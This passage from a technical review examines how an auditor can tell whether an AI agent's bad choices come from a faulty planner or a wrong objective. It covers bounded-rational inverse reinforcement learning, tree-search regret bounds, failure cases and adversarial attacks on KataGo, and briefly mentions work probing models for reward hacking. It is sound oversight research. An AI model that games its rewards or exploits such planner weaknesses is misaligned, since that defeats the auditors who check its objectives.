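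The Boltzmann model assumes that mistakes are random and that serious ones are rare. But a fixed limit on lookahead can cause the same serious mistake on every run. An auditor who used this model and saw the agent take the same detour in 100 out of 100 runs would conclude that the agent's objective R ranks the detour highest, and so mistake a lookahead limit for a wrong objective.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model the agent's search for a plan. Their simulated agent explores possible future states up to a randomly drawn limit, favouring those with a low estimated total cost. It then follows the resulting partial plan, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer keeps many hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan for reaching it. As the agent moves,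 the observer extends the plans and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the moves.

This lets the observer recognise a goal from a failed attempt. In one maze, the agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its first key to get closer to the gem without collecting two other keys it needs, and gets stuck. The method still identifies the blue gem as the goal. Across ten trajectories, six of them inefficient or failed, its estimates correlated at 0.89 with the average judgement of eight people, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann method.

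The results on accuracy are more mixed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave that Boltzmann method an unrealistic advantage by supplying in advance the states the agent would visit. With that help, it identified the right goal more often than their own method in all four test domains after three-quarters of each trajectory. Without the help, it did much worse in three of the four, largely because its calculations didn't converge. Each domain also had a fixed list of between 3 and 20 possible goals, which rules out the degenerate objectives before the agent acts.

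### Inferring the goal and the compute together

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate an agent's reward and its computing budget from the same behaviour. They assume that the agent draws a budget b, runs a known planning algorithm for b steps, and then acts. The method looks for the reward settings θ and budget settings η that make the observed choices most probable, by maximising the sum over those choices of

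log Σ_b p(b | η) · π(a | s; R_θ, b)

Here p(b | η) is the probability that the agent had budget b, and π(a | s; R_θ, b) is the probability that a planner with budget b and reward R_θ would take action a in situation s. Running the planner separately for every budget would be slow, so the method uses anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and return an approximate answer. A single run up to the largest budget also produces the answers for all the smaller ones.

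Suppose the delivery agent takes the shortcut when its advantage appears on the third street but takes the detour when that advantage appears on the sixth, although the shortcut is worth the same in both cases. A Boltzmann model assigns the shortcut the same probability both times, because that probability depends only on how good the routes are, not on how hard they are to find. Both choices fit a single objective if the agent plans only five streets ahead. An auditor can then infer the agent's preferred route from the easy case and its planning depth from the hard one.

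The inference depends on keeping the objective simple. If R could also give lower scores to shortcuts whose advantage appears late, a perfect planner would explain the same two choices. Jacob and colleagues avoid this in their maze experiment by allowing only one reward value for each exit.

They tested the method on routes, language and chess:

| Task | What the budget counts | Accuracy with inferred budget | Accuracy of comparison model |
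|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting moves in mazes | Steps of lookahead | 44% | 20% (Boltzmann) |
| Identifying the colour a speaker means, players grouped by skill | Rounds of reasoning about the other player | 84.0% | 83.9% (Boltzmann) |
| The same, games grouped by difficulty | Rounds of reasoning about the other player | 82.7% | 83.5% (Boltzmann) |
| Predicting human chess moves, players grouped by rating | Positions searched | 44.2% | 43.8% (inferred exploration setting) |

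The maze result is the most impressive, but Jacob and colleagues generated the routes with the same model they then fitted. The result therefore shows that the method can work when its assumptions are exactly right. Even then, the method recovered the budgets almost perfectly but not the rewards, and they suggest that errors in the inferred rewards caused all the remaining prediction errors.

In the language task, one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three. A model that took every description literally already scored 83.3%, leaving little room to improve. The inferred budgets were more informative than the accuracy. The weakest players looked like purely literal speakers, while stronger ones sometimes reasoned about how the listener would understand them.

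In chess, the inferred compute budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, as expected. But Jacob and colleagues first used about six million moves to learn how to value positions, then fitted only the budget. The result therefore supports inferring the budget when the objective is known, but doesn't test whether the method can infer both at once.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

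Even a perfect model of the planner leaves some ambiguity about the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out this result for a standard noisy planner when the observer knows how the world works and how much the agent discounts later rewards. Even with unlimited data, the observer can identify the reward only up to "potential shaping", which moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing which policy is best. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to a much broader class of state and action spaces, and adds that behaviour does not determine the reward for anything the agent has no chance of doing.

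Potential shaping is harmless if the auditor models the planner correctly, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that it can mislead if the model is wrong. Suppose the delivery agent values a reward one step later at 95% of its full value, and the auditor assumes 96%. The auditor could take any reward that fits the agent's behaviour under that assumption, add 96 points for entering Mill Street and subtract 100 for the step after it. At the assumed discount the changes cancel, since 96 − 0.96 × 100 = 0, so the altered reward fits equally well. At the agent's true discount they add up to 96 − 0.95 × 100 = +1, a preference for Mill Street that the agent doesn't have. Multiplying both changes by a thousand makes the false preference a thousand times larger, and the altered reward still fits.

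Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they rank them in opposite order). Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount is even slightly wrong, an observer using any of the standard planner models is not guaranteed to infer a reward closer than 0.5 to the true one.

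The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about how actions affect the world. Suppose a robot is on a slippery floor, where trying to move right is equally likely to take it right, up-right or down-right. One possible reward function gives 1 for each of those outcomes. Another gives −1 for going right or down-right and 3 for going up-right, so on average it also favours trying to move right. An observer can't tell from behaviour on the slippery floor which reward function the robot has, but on a dry floor, where the robot goes exactly where it steers, the second would penalise moving right. Some errors are harmless, such as a wrong β in the Boltzmann model, which doesn't change the inferred ranking of policies.

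These are worst-case results, and an observer who knows more about the likely objective may avoid them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their method on agents that did not plan the way it assumed. In the gem mazes, where a random guess is right a third of the time, accuracy fell from 73% to 53% when the agents gave up searching much sooner than the method assumed. With five human players, whose planning method nobody knew, accuracy was 79%. A rough model of the planner can be good enough for choosing among three gems, even though it may fail badly when the reward can take any form. However, an auditor's short list of candidate goals may not include the wrong objective that the agent actually has.

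Recent work on language models tries to measure the ambiguity or reduce it. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over a model's possible objectives, shows that it narrows with more evidence, and identifies prompts on which the inferred objective is unreliable. *Learning from Failures* (2025) reduces the set of rewards that fit the behaviour by focusing on cases where the inferred reward is uncertain or wrong. But as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out, every such method has to specify how behaviour relates to reward. If that specification is wrong, more data could make an auditor more confident in the wrong objective.

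*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers all the world models that could have produced an agent's past behaviour and works out which actions they would allow in a new situation. If none of them allows a dangerous action, the auditor may not need to know which one the agent has.

### What an auditor of software can do

The impossibility result applies to someone who can only watch the agent's behaviour. A software auditor can often also set the agent's compute, choose its inputs and, in some systems, replace its objective.

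Replacing the objective is especially useful. Suppose the delivery agent has a separate scoring module, and the auditor replaces it with one that gives the safe route 1 and everything else 0. An indifferent planner would still take the detour, and an anti-greedy planner would take anything except the safe route. If the agent takes the safe route, the auditor can reject both explanations. The auditor can repeat this with many objectives whose best plans are known, to measure how the planner fails instead of assuming it. An agent that is a single trained network has no separate scoring module to replace. Putting a new goal in its prompt isn't equivalent, because the network may combine the instruction with goals it learned in training.

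Changing the compute or the inputs helps an auditor tell a poor planner from a wrong objective when the auditor knows from the code that the change affects the search but not the objective. Without that knowledge, the impossibility result still applies, because the auditor could count the compute setting as part of the situation, and the degenerate pairs would then fit the behaviour at every setting. An auditor can easily check that the objective stays fixed in a tree search, but not in a language model, whose extra reasoning might also change which goal it pursues.

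An auditor can also tell a poor planner from a wrong objective by reading the agent's code. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him. One program for Alice could estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above half. Another could estimate it from Bob's confident manner and call if it is below half. Both call, but anyone reading the programs can see in which one Alice wants to win. This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and the internal values of a neural network have no names.

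Researchers are looking inside neural networks for evidence about an agent's objective. *IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the objective of a language model trained on human feedback as a separate network, then searches that network for features linked to reward hacking. Arghal and colleagues instead looked inside the agent itself. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, and it had to navigate grids. When they added a key but no door for it to open, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. This could reflect a learned preference for keys, or a planning habit from tasks in which keys are useful.

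In their main navigation task, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small models that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. An auditor could use such a map to check whether an odd move came from a false belief about the grid.

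## How much error do the regret bounds for tree search allow?

An auditor who has the agent's code may find that its planner is Monte Carlo tree search. Regret bounds for this family of planners are proven upper limits on the value lost with a given number of rollouts. If an agent lost more than its bound allows, search noise probably isn't the reason. The bounds for simple problems give usable numbers, but most bounds for full tree search are far too loose or contain constants that nobody has calculated.

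### How the algorithm works

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures. The root is the present situation, each branch is an action, and each node further down is a situation that an action may lead to. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *On Effective Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe four steps, which the planner repeats for every rollout:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the planner follows actions already in the tree until it reaches a node with an untried action.
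2. **Expansion.** It tries that action and adds the resulting situation to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** It plays on from there with a simple default policy, such as random moves, and records the reward.
4. **Backpropagation.** It goes back up the path and updates the visit count and average reward of every action it took.

The best-known version is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced it in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006). During selection, UCT takes the action a with the highest value of

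Q(a) + c √(ln n / n_a)

Here Q(a) is the average reward after taking a, n is the number of visits to the node, n_a is the number of times the planner chose a there, and c controls how much the planner explores. Suppose a delivery agent has tried Mill Street 80 times with an average reward of 0.70, and Canal Street 20 times with an average of 0.50. With c = √2, Mill Street scores 1.04 and Canal Street scores 1.18, so the next rollout goes down Canal Street despite its lower average.

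When time runs out, the planner recommends one action at the root. *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes* (Feldman and Domshlak, 2012) points out that nobody properly specified how UCT should make this final choice. Some programs take the action with the highest average, and others take the one with the most visits. An auditor should find out which rule the planner uses, because it affects what a bound implies.

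### Cumulative and simple regret

UCT's selection rule comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler wants low cumulative regret, which is the total shortfall over all pulls. A planner's rollouts are imaginary, so only the street that the real van takes matters. Sending 30 simulated vans down a bad street just uses computing time.

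Simple regret measures the loss from that final choice. *Variance Driven Exploration* (2026) defines it, after T rollouts, as

E[Q\*(s₀, a\*) − Q\*(s₀, â_T)]

where Q\* is the value of taking an action in the present situation s₀ and then acting as well as possible, a\* is the best action, and â_T is the recommended one. This is the planner approximation error for one decision, averaged over the randomness of the search, so it is the regret an auditor needs. Over a whole trip the losses add up: an agent that may lose 0.05 at each of 20 decisions may lose 1 in total.

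*MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2012) cites a proof that in many cases smaller cumulative regret means larger simple regret. A gambler who wants to earn money will soon stop testing doubtful machines, but a planner has reason to keep testing doubtful actions, because one of them may be the best. Liu and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about which regret a planner should minimise inside the tree, where nodes also have to pass accurate values upwards. The auditor measures the loss from the action the planner finally took, whichever regret it minimised inside the tree.

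*Beyond Expected Values* (2026) uses "simple regret" differently, to mean the gap between the true value of the root and the planner's estimate of it. An auditor can't compare that gap directly with an observed loss, because a planner can choose the best street while badly misjudging how long it will take.

### Turning a bound into a test

In the simplest case, a planner compares two streets by running N independent rollouts of each, then takes the street whose rollouts have the higher average reward. Each rollout earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the better street is worth 0.2 more on average.

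Pair each rollout of the better street with one of the worse. Each difference lies between −1 and 1 and has an expected value of 0.2. The planner can go wrong only if the N differences average zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent samples strays from its expected value, then gives

P(planner prefers the worse street) ≤ exp(−N × 0.2² / 2)

This bound is 0.37 with 50 rollouts per street and 0.0003 with 400. It is the one-step case of a bound that Feldman and Domshlak state for longer plans.

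If the auditor doesn't know the gap, the same formula gives a cap on the loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner loses no more than

√(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

For δ = 5%, the cap is 0.35 with 50 rollouts per street and 0.12 with 400. It holds for any gap because the planner is very unlikely to choose the wrong street if the gap is larger than the cap, and if the gap is smaller, the regret from choosing the wrong street is less than the cap.

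Suppose the delivery agent's objective R is the same as the intended objective U, so that the safe route, the shortcut and the detour are worth 10, 2 and 4, and that single rollouts score between 0 and 20. The detour's loss of 6 is then 0.3 of the range. Since there are two inferior routes, the chance of losing at least that much is no more than 2 exp(−N × 0.3² / 2), which is 21% for 50 rollouts per route and 2% for 100. After 100 rollouts per route, an auditor working at the 5% level can reject the joint hypothesis that the agent had the right objective, the right world model and a working planner.

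The rejection does not show which of the three failed. R may give pedestrians too little weight, the map may show the safe route as closed, or a bug may make every rollout reuse the same random numbers. If the auditor can read R, they can repeat the test using regret under R. The delivery agent's R gives the routes 8, 9 and 5, so the detour's regret under R is 4, or 0.2 of the range. With 100 rollouts per route, the bound allows a 14% chance of preferring the detour to the shortcut. Search noise could therefore explain the loss under R but not the loss under U, which points to the objective or the world model. Calculating regret under R inside the agent's own world model also removes the effect of map errors, so an excessive loss there means that the planner is not working as described.

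The loss in these tests is a difference between expected values, not between outcomes, so a van that takes the best street has zero loss even if it gets stuck behind an accident.

Audits also tend to start with an agent's worst decision, which makes false alarms likely. Among 1,000 decisions by a sound agent, a test at the 5% level could reject up to 50 on average. Dividing δ by 1,000 corrects for this. With 400 rollouts per street, the correction raises the cap only from 0.12 to 0.22.

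Passing the test is weak evidence that the objective is right, partly because the bound is so loose. The test will rarely flag a sound agent, but it will miss many faults. If the van arrives on time on 70% of rollouts down one street and 50% down the other, the bound allows a 37% chance of choosing the worse street after 50 rollouts each, while the actual chance is about 2%.

### Why UCT needs more care

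The calculation above assumed a fixed number of independent rollouts per street. UCT instead uses earlier results to decide where to send each rollout. If a good street has an unlucky start, UCT visits it less often and takes longer to correct the low average. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, explains that the number of samples then depends on the average, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly. For slot machines with fixed odds, mathematicians have proofs that handle this dependence.

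In a tree, the odds also change as the planner learns from earlier rollouts. Early rollouts down Mill Street turn at random at the next junction, while later ones mostly turn the right way. The average for Mill Street includes both, so it tends to be too low, and each result depends on those before it. *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (Chang, 2024) describes this average as one over samples of possibly different random variables, to which the usual law of large numbers does not apply.

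Kocsis and Szepesvári enlarged the exploration bonus to allow for drift in the rewards. They argued from the bottom of the tree upwards that if the averages at one level converge quickly enough, so do those at the level above. They claimed that the error in the root's estimated value shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n, where n is the number of rollouts, and that the probability of choosing a wrong action falls as a power of n.

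Even if the second claim is true, it is no use for a test. For a gap of 0.2, the exponent in the formula is about 0.000015ρ, where ρ is an unspecified positive constant. If ρ were 1, going from one rollout to a million would lower the bound by only 0.02%. UCT did far better than that in the paper's experiments on random game trees, where it converged on the correct move in about as many steps as alpha-beta, a standard exact search.

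The proof also had a gap, which Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, traced to the claim that large departures from the expected regret are exponentially rare at every node. The proof of that claim used a lemma that requires samples to be independent in a way that rollouts in a tree are not. Shah and his colleagues doubt the claim can be proved as stated, because earlier work had found that large departures are not exponentially rare even for ordinary slot machines.

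They changed the algorithm to get a result they could prove. In place of √(ln n), their exploration bonus uses n^(1/4), so it is proportional to n^(1/4) / √n_a. After a million visits to a node, √(ln n) is only 3.7 while n^(1/4) is 32, so the corrected planner returns to neglected actions much more often. For this version they prove

|E[V̂_n] − V\*| ≤ γ^H ε₀ + O(n^(−1/2))

V\* is the true value of the root, and V̂_n is the planner's estimate after n rollouts. H is the depth of the tree, γ is the discount on later rewards, and ε₀ is the largest error in the values the planner assigns to situations at the bottom of the tree. O(n^(−1/2)) means the last term shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √n.

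More rollouts reduce only the last term. With a discount of 0.95 and a depth of 20, the bound still allows 36% of the error ε₀ to reach the root however long the search runs. Many agents use a trained network to value those final situations, and an auditor should not mistake the network's errors for search noise.

The theorem covers only actions with predictable outcomes, and it limits the error in the root's estimated value, not the loss from the chosen action. An auditor can derive a limit on that loss if the agent takes its most-visited action and the values at the bottom of the tree are exact. Every rollout that starts with an action worth 0.2 less than the best then returns at least 0.2 less on average. With K actions, the most-visited one started at least 1/K of the rollouts, so its expected loss is at most K times the shortfall in the root's value. This limit does not hold for an agent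 that takes the action with the highest average, because a rarely tried action may have a high average by chance.

The conversion still doesn't produce a number, because the theorem doesn't give the constant in its last term. Shah, Xie and Xu prove a more detailed bound for a single node. Part of the error in that bound grows with the inverse square of the gap between the best and second-best actions, so halving the gap can quadruple that part.

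Chang calls the corrected rate "dispiriting" and shows that a simpler method converges faster in theory, with an error proportional to ln(n)/n. The simpler method treats every complete policy as a separate slot machine. With two actions, ten situations and five steps, there are about 10^15 policies, and the guarantee applies only once the number of rollouts reaches the number of policies.

### Algorithms built for the final choice

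*Doing Better Than UCT* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2014) gives a bound on the simple regret of UCT's selection rule at a single node. With a common setting of the rule and two actions whose expected rewards differ by 0.2, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.01), where n is the number of rollouts. It is still 0.35 after a million rollouts, but the wrong choice loses only 0.2, so an auditor who used the bound would never reject anything. The bound for sampling both actions equally often shrinks exponentially, yet the paper reports that UCT's rule seems to do better in practice. The weak bound therefore reflects what mathematicians have managed to prove, and does not show that the planner is bad.

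Their alternative uses the ordinary UCT rule everywhere except at the root, where it gives half the rollouts to the action that currently looks best and divides the rest among the others. In most of their experiments, on random trees and a simulated sailing problem, this gave lower simple regret than UCT.

Feldman and Domshlak's algorithm, BRUE, separates exploring from estimating within each rollout. It chooses actions at random up to a switching point and then takes the actions that currently look best. It updates only the estimate for the action just before the switch, so random moves higher up don't distort the averages. They prove that the simple regret is at most

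H c e^(−c′n)

which shrinks exponentially, and they give formulas for both constants.

The constants are very large, however. In a tree with two actions, two steps, a smallest gap of 0.2 and no randomness, four rollouts are enough to try every plan, but the bound on BRUE's chance of error stays above 100% until about 620,000 rollouts. Feldman and Domshlak say that more careful proofs could probably tighten the bound. Its dependence on the gap is harder to avoid. They cite a result that no exponential bound can hold for all gaps, even when there is only one decision to make.

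Flat-UCB, from *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007), does give a usable number in a small tree. It treats each complete path as a separate option with fixed odds, so the rewards for each path are independent. For ten successive two-way choices and a gap of 0.2, the formula limits cumulative regret to about 450,000 with 95% probability, however long the search runs. If that limit holds, the more-visited action at the root must be the best one after about 4.5 million rollouts, because choosing the other more than half the time would have produced more regret. The paper also constructs a tree that keeps ordinary UCT from finding the best path for an astronomically long time.

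Before using any of these bounds, an auditor has to check that the program runs the algorithm in the theorem. In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman (2013) reviewed successful systems whose developers said they used UCT. All of them also used other methods to estimate the value of actions, and much of their strength seemed to come from those additions. MoGo, one of the strongest Go programs of its time, worked best with the exploration bonus set to zero, which removes the part of UCT that the proofs depend on.

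### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent proofs cover more kinds of problems. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, extended the analysis by Shah, Xie and Xu to actions with random outcomes, provided the probabilities stay fixed. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) had already proved convergence for random outcomes using a different way of averaging rewards, and *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) extended this result to continuous problems. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) adapted the same kind of proof to planners that avoid risk.

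Cömer and colleagues come closest to what an auditor wants. They say that anyone who can estimate the smallest gap can calculate how many rollouts are enough to get within ε of the best action with a chosen probability. They also ran a planner on FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent slips on ice. Over ten runs per setting, the regret became smaller and more consistent as rollouts increased. But the regret they plotted is the error in the estimated value of the best action, so it does not show how often the planner chose a worse one.

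The gap also appears in other recent results. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026), a constant in the algorithm itself depends on it. *Agent Alpha* (2026), which uses a UCT-style search to operate a computer, bounds the number of times the search selects a worse action by roughly 8σ² ln T / Δ², where T is the number of rollouts, Δ is the gap and σ² is a measure of how much the results vary. With a gap of 0.2 and σ = 0.3, the bound allows about 83 of the first 100 rollouts to go to the worse action. The proof also follows the standard UCT argument, so an auditor should check how it handles dependence between rollouts.

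*EGG-SR* (2025) restates a bound on simple regret that depends on κ, the effective number of near-best branches at each step, rather than on the gap. With a discount of 0.95, halving the bound takes about 3.6 times as many rollouts if κ is 1.1 and about 12,000 times as many if κ is 2. An auditor would have to know most of the near-best plans to tell which value of κ applied.

Two other papers from 2026 address questions closer to the auditor's. *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search* studies how to find a nearly best action with a fixed number of rollouts. *An Efficient Algorithm for Thresholding Monte Carlo Tree Search* gives a method for deciding, with a limited probability of error, whether the value of the root exceeds a chosen threshold. If an auditor set the threshold slightly above the value of the detour, a "yes" would mean that a better route existed.

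### Which quantities an auditor can know

| Quantity in the bounds | Where an auditor could get it |
|---|---|
| Number of rollouts | The agent's logs |
| Exploration bonus and rule for the final choice | The code |
| Number of actions, depth and discount | The code |
| Range of rewards | R, if the auditor can read it |
| Probability of the least likely outcome | The world model, if it states probabilities |
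| Gap between the best and second-best actions | Solving the problem, or estimating the gap with a stronger search |
| Error of the values at the bottom of the tree | Comparison with a stronger search |
| Effective number of near-best branches | Knowledge of most of the near-best plans |
| Constants hidden by O(…) | Often nowhere |

The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes worst-case bounds, which hold for any gaps in value between the best action and the others, from bounds that use those gaps and are often tighter. For a single decision, an auditor can sometimes use the tighter kind without solving the problem first. If the joint hypothesis is true, R and U are the same, so the observed loss under U is also the gap under R between the best action and the chosen one. The delivery example got its figure of 0.3 this way. Bounds for deeper trees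 also need the gaps at later decisions, which an auditor can't get from the observed loss.

An auditor can avoid most of these unknowns by running new rollouts instead of analysing the agent's search. The safe route and the detour are both fixed plans, so repeated simulations of each are independent and the simple formula applies. Suppose the auditor runs 400 rollouts of each and rescales scores under R to between 0 and 1. If the safe route leads by more than 0.12, the auditor can conclude at the 5% level that R ranks it higher. This is Ng's Optimization Verification test with an allowance for noise, and it works whatever search algorithm the agent used.

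## When can a planner with the right objective fail in a systematic way?

A fixed limit on lookahead can make a planner repeat the same error on every run, which an auditor may mistake for a wrong objective. Tree search without such a limit can also repeat an error, and in some trees correcting it would take more rollouts than any computer could run.

### A street with tempting exits

The standard example is a tree that Coquelin and Munos constructed, now known as the D-chain. It can be described as a street with D junctions, where a van can either turn off or carry on at each one. Turning off at junction n earns a reward of 1 − n/D, and carrying on past every junction earns 1. With ten junctions, the rewards for turning off are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on down to 0. Nothing is random, and the planner has the right objective and a perfect map.

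UCT soon finds that the first exit gives a reward of 0.9. The average reward for continuing cannot exceed 0.8 until a rollout reaches the end of the street, so UCT sends most rollouts down the first exit and continues only when its exploration bonus is large enough to offset the difference. The same thing happens at the second junction to the few rollouts that continue, and even fewer get past the third.

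The original proof contained an oversight, which Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected. Their simplest case is "polynomial UCT", a version that explores more than the usual one. If m rollouts have reached a junction and m_i of them took option i, that option gets a bonus of

√(√m / m_i)

Let m(d) be the number of rollouts that have carried on past junction d just before the planner reaches the end of the street for the first time. The total number of rollouts so far is then m(0). At junction d, the exit's average is at least 1/D higher than the average for carrying on. The planner will carry on only if the bonus for doing so is at least 1/D:

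√(√m(d−1) / m(d)) ≥ 1/D

Rearranging this gives

m(d−1) ≥ (m(d) / D²)²

Once the required number of rollouts is large, it roughly squares with each step back towards the start of the street. Suppose the street has 25 junctions, so D² is 625, and 10 million rollouts must continue past a certain junction. Then at least 256 million must reach that junction, 168 billion must reach the one before it, and about 7 × 10^16 must reach the one before that.

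Orseau and Munos put the minimum for 25 junctions at 2^1024 rollouts, a number with more than 300 digits. A breadth-first search, which works through the tree level by level, needs about 2^25 steps, or 34 million. For the selection rule of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, they put the minimum at 2^2048 rollouts for only 20 junctions. The paper's compact formulas give much smaller numbers at these depths, 2^16 and 2^256 respectively, because the derivation drops several terms. Applying the full inequalities one junction at a time gives totals above 2^1024 and 2^2048. For ordinary UCT, the bound is a tower of exponentials that gets taller as the street gets longer.

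UCT is proven to find the best route eventually, but in practice the van turns off at the first junction on every run. When Painter, Baioumy and colleagues (2024) ran UCT on the ten-junction version in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration*, it recommended the first exit. An auditor who saw this repeatedly could reasonably conclude that the agent's objective favours quick rewards. Ng's Optimization Verification test would correct that impression if the auditor thought to use the end of the street as the reference. Since nothing is random, one simulated trip is enough to show that R gives the full route 1 and the first exit only 0.9.

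The van loses only 1/D here, or 0.04 on a street with 25 junctions, but the loss is small only because of the rewards in this example. If we halve the reward at every exit and leave the reward at the end of the street at 1, the van loses more than half of the best possible reward. The recursion changes only by replacing D² with 4D², so the number of rollouts still grows extremely fast as the street gets longer.

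The other limits matter more for real systems. The AlphaZero proof assumes that the neural network gives both options the same prior probability and that the value of an option is the average of its rewards. Real programs use a trained network to suggest moves and estimate values, and a good network could direct rollouts towards the end of the street much sooner. Orseau and Munos also point out that in a deterministic tree, a planner can avoid the problem by never visiting a finished path twice. It would try each exit once and reach the end of the street after at most D + 1 rollouts. This fails if each exit leads into an endless set of further choices.

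### Traps, and lookahead that makes things worse

Chess has a more natural version of the problem. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) describes traps, where one wrong move gives the opponent a fairly simple winning strategy. These traps are abundant even in grandmaster games, and some are only a few moves deep.

A planner that scores moves by averaging random rollouts has trouble detecting traps. Suppose a move leaves the opponent with 30 replies, of which 29 are harmless and one wins by force. Random rollouts pick the winning reply only about once in 30 tries, so the move's average still looks good. The planner has to visit the position many times before it concentrates on the reply a competent opponent would choose. A program that checks every line to the same depth finds that reply immediately.

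Some tree searches can handle traps, however. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) reports that in the board game Breakthrough, a search could handle shallow traps if its rollouts played immediately winning moves, blocked the opponent's, and preferred good captures. An efficient program that marked positions as proven wins or losses could handle them even with random rollouts. An auditor who suspects a trap should check whether the agent's code uses either method.

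More search usually improves a planner's decisions, but it can also make them worse, an effect called lookahead pathology. Researchers first found it in the 1980s in minimax search, which assumes that both players choose their best moves. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) showed that it can also occur in UCT.

The study generated artificial two-player games in which every position is a win for one side. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win. Each other move gives up the win with a probability called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 1, only one move keeps the win.

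In one such game, each position has two moves. The agent is winning, so one of its moves wins and the other loses. The table shows the share of positions below each move that are wins for the agent.

| Moves played, counting both sides | Below the right move | Below the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |

The gap shrinks by a factor of four with every further pair of moves. A planner that spreads its search evenly and averages the results will therefore find less difference between the moves the deeper it searches, even if it evaluates every position perfectly. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT shows the pathology at a critical rate of 1 if its exploration setting is high enough, and in their experiments much lower settings also produced it.

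They ran UCT on 500 games for each combination of settings, with between 10 and 100,000 search steps per decision. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse choices in every combination. At 0.9, the effect was clearest when there were many possible moves and the planner explored more evenly. At 0.5, it almost disappeared. Minimax also showed the effect, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

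Nguyen and Ramanujan used the chess program Stockfish to estimate that 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9. That doesn't mean tree search gets worse at chess with more time, because critical rates vary during a real game, and earlier work had found this pathology only in certain parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah. Their paper leaves open whether the pathology affects UCT in real applications.

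The artificial games are enough to show that a decline with more search does not prove the objective is wrong. In Stahlberg and Byrne's translation experiment, the outputs got worse under U while their scores under R improved, whereas in lookahead pathology the chosen moves get worse under R as well.

### The attacks on KataGo

The best-studied systematic failure of a strong planner comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones. KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to choose a move. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined for each move. KataGo is designed to win and its users want it to win, so there is little room for dispute about the objective.

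In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. This adversary could query a copy of KataGo's network while it searched, but couldn't see the network's weights. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing, which ended the game early. The researchers blocked that with a simple rule and trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it.

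The adversary loses to human amateurs at Go, but it won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than the best humans. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help.

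KataGo was pursuing the right goal in these games but badly misjudged the position. For most of a typical lost game, its network put its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture of a large group of its stones. These estimates rule out the possibility that KataGo was indifferent to losing large groups, which an observer who knew only the games might suspect.

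The result of Ng's test therefore depends on what the auditor uses as R. If R is the actual result of the game, a move that saves the ring scores higher than the move KataGo played, and the auditor correctly attributes the error to the planner. If R is the network's estimated chance of winning, the fatal move may score just as high as the saving one, and the auditor may wrongly attribute the error to the objective. The estimate is only the planner's approximation of the objective, so improving it through training would not change the objective itself.

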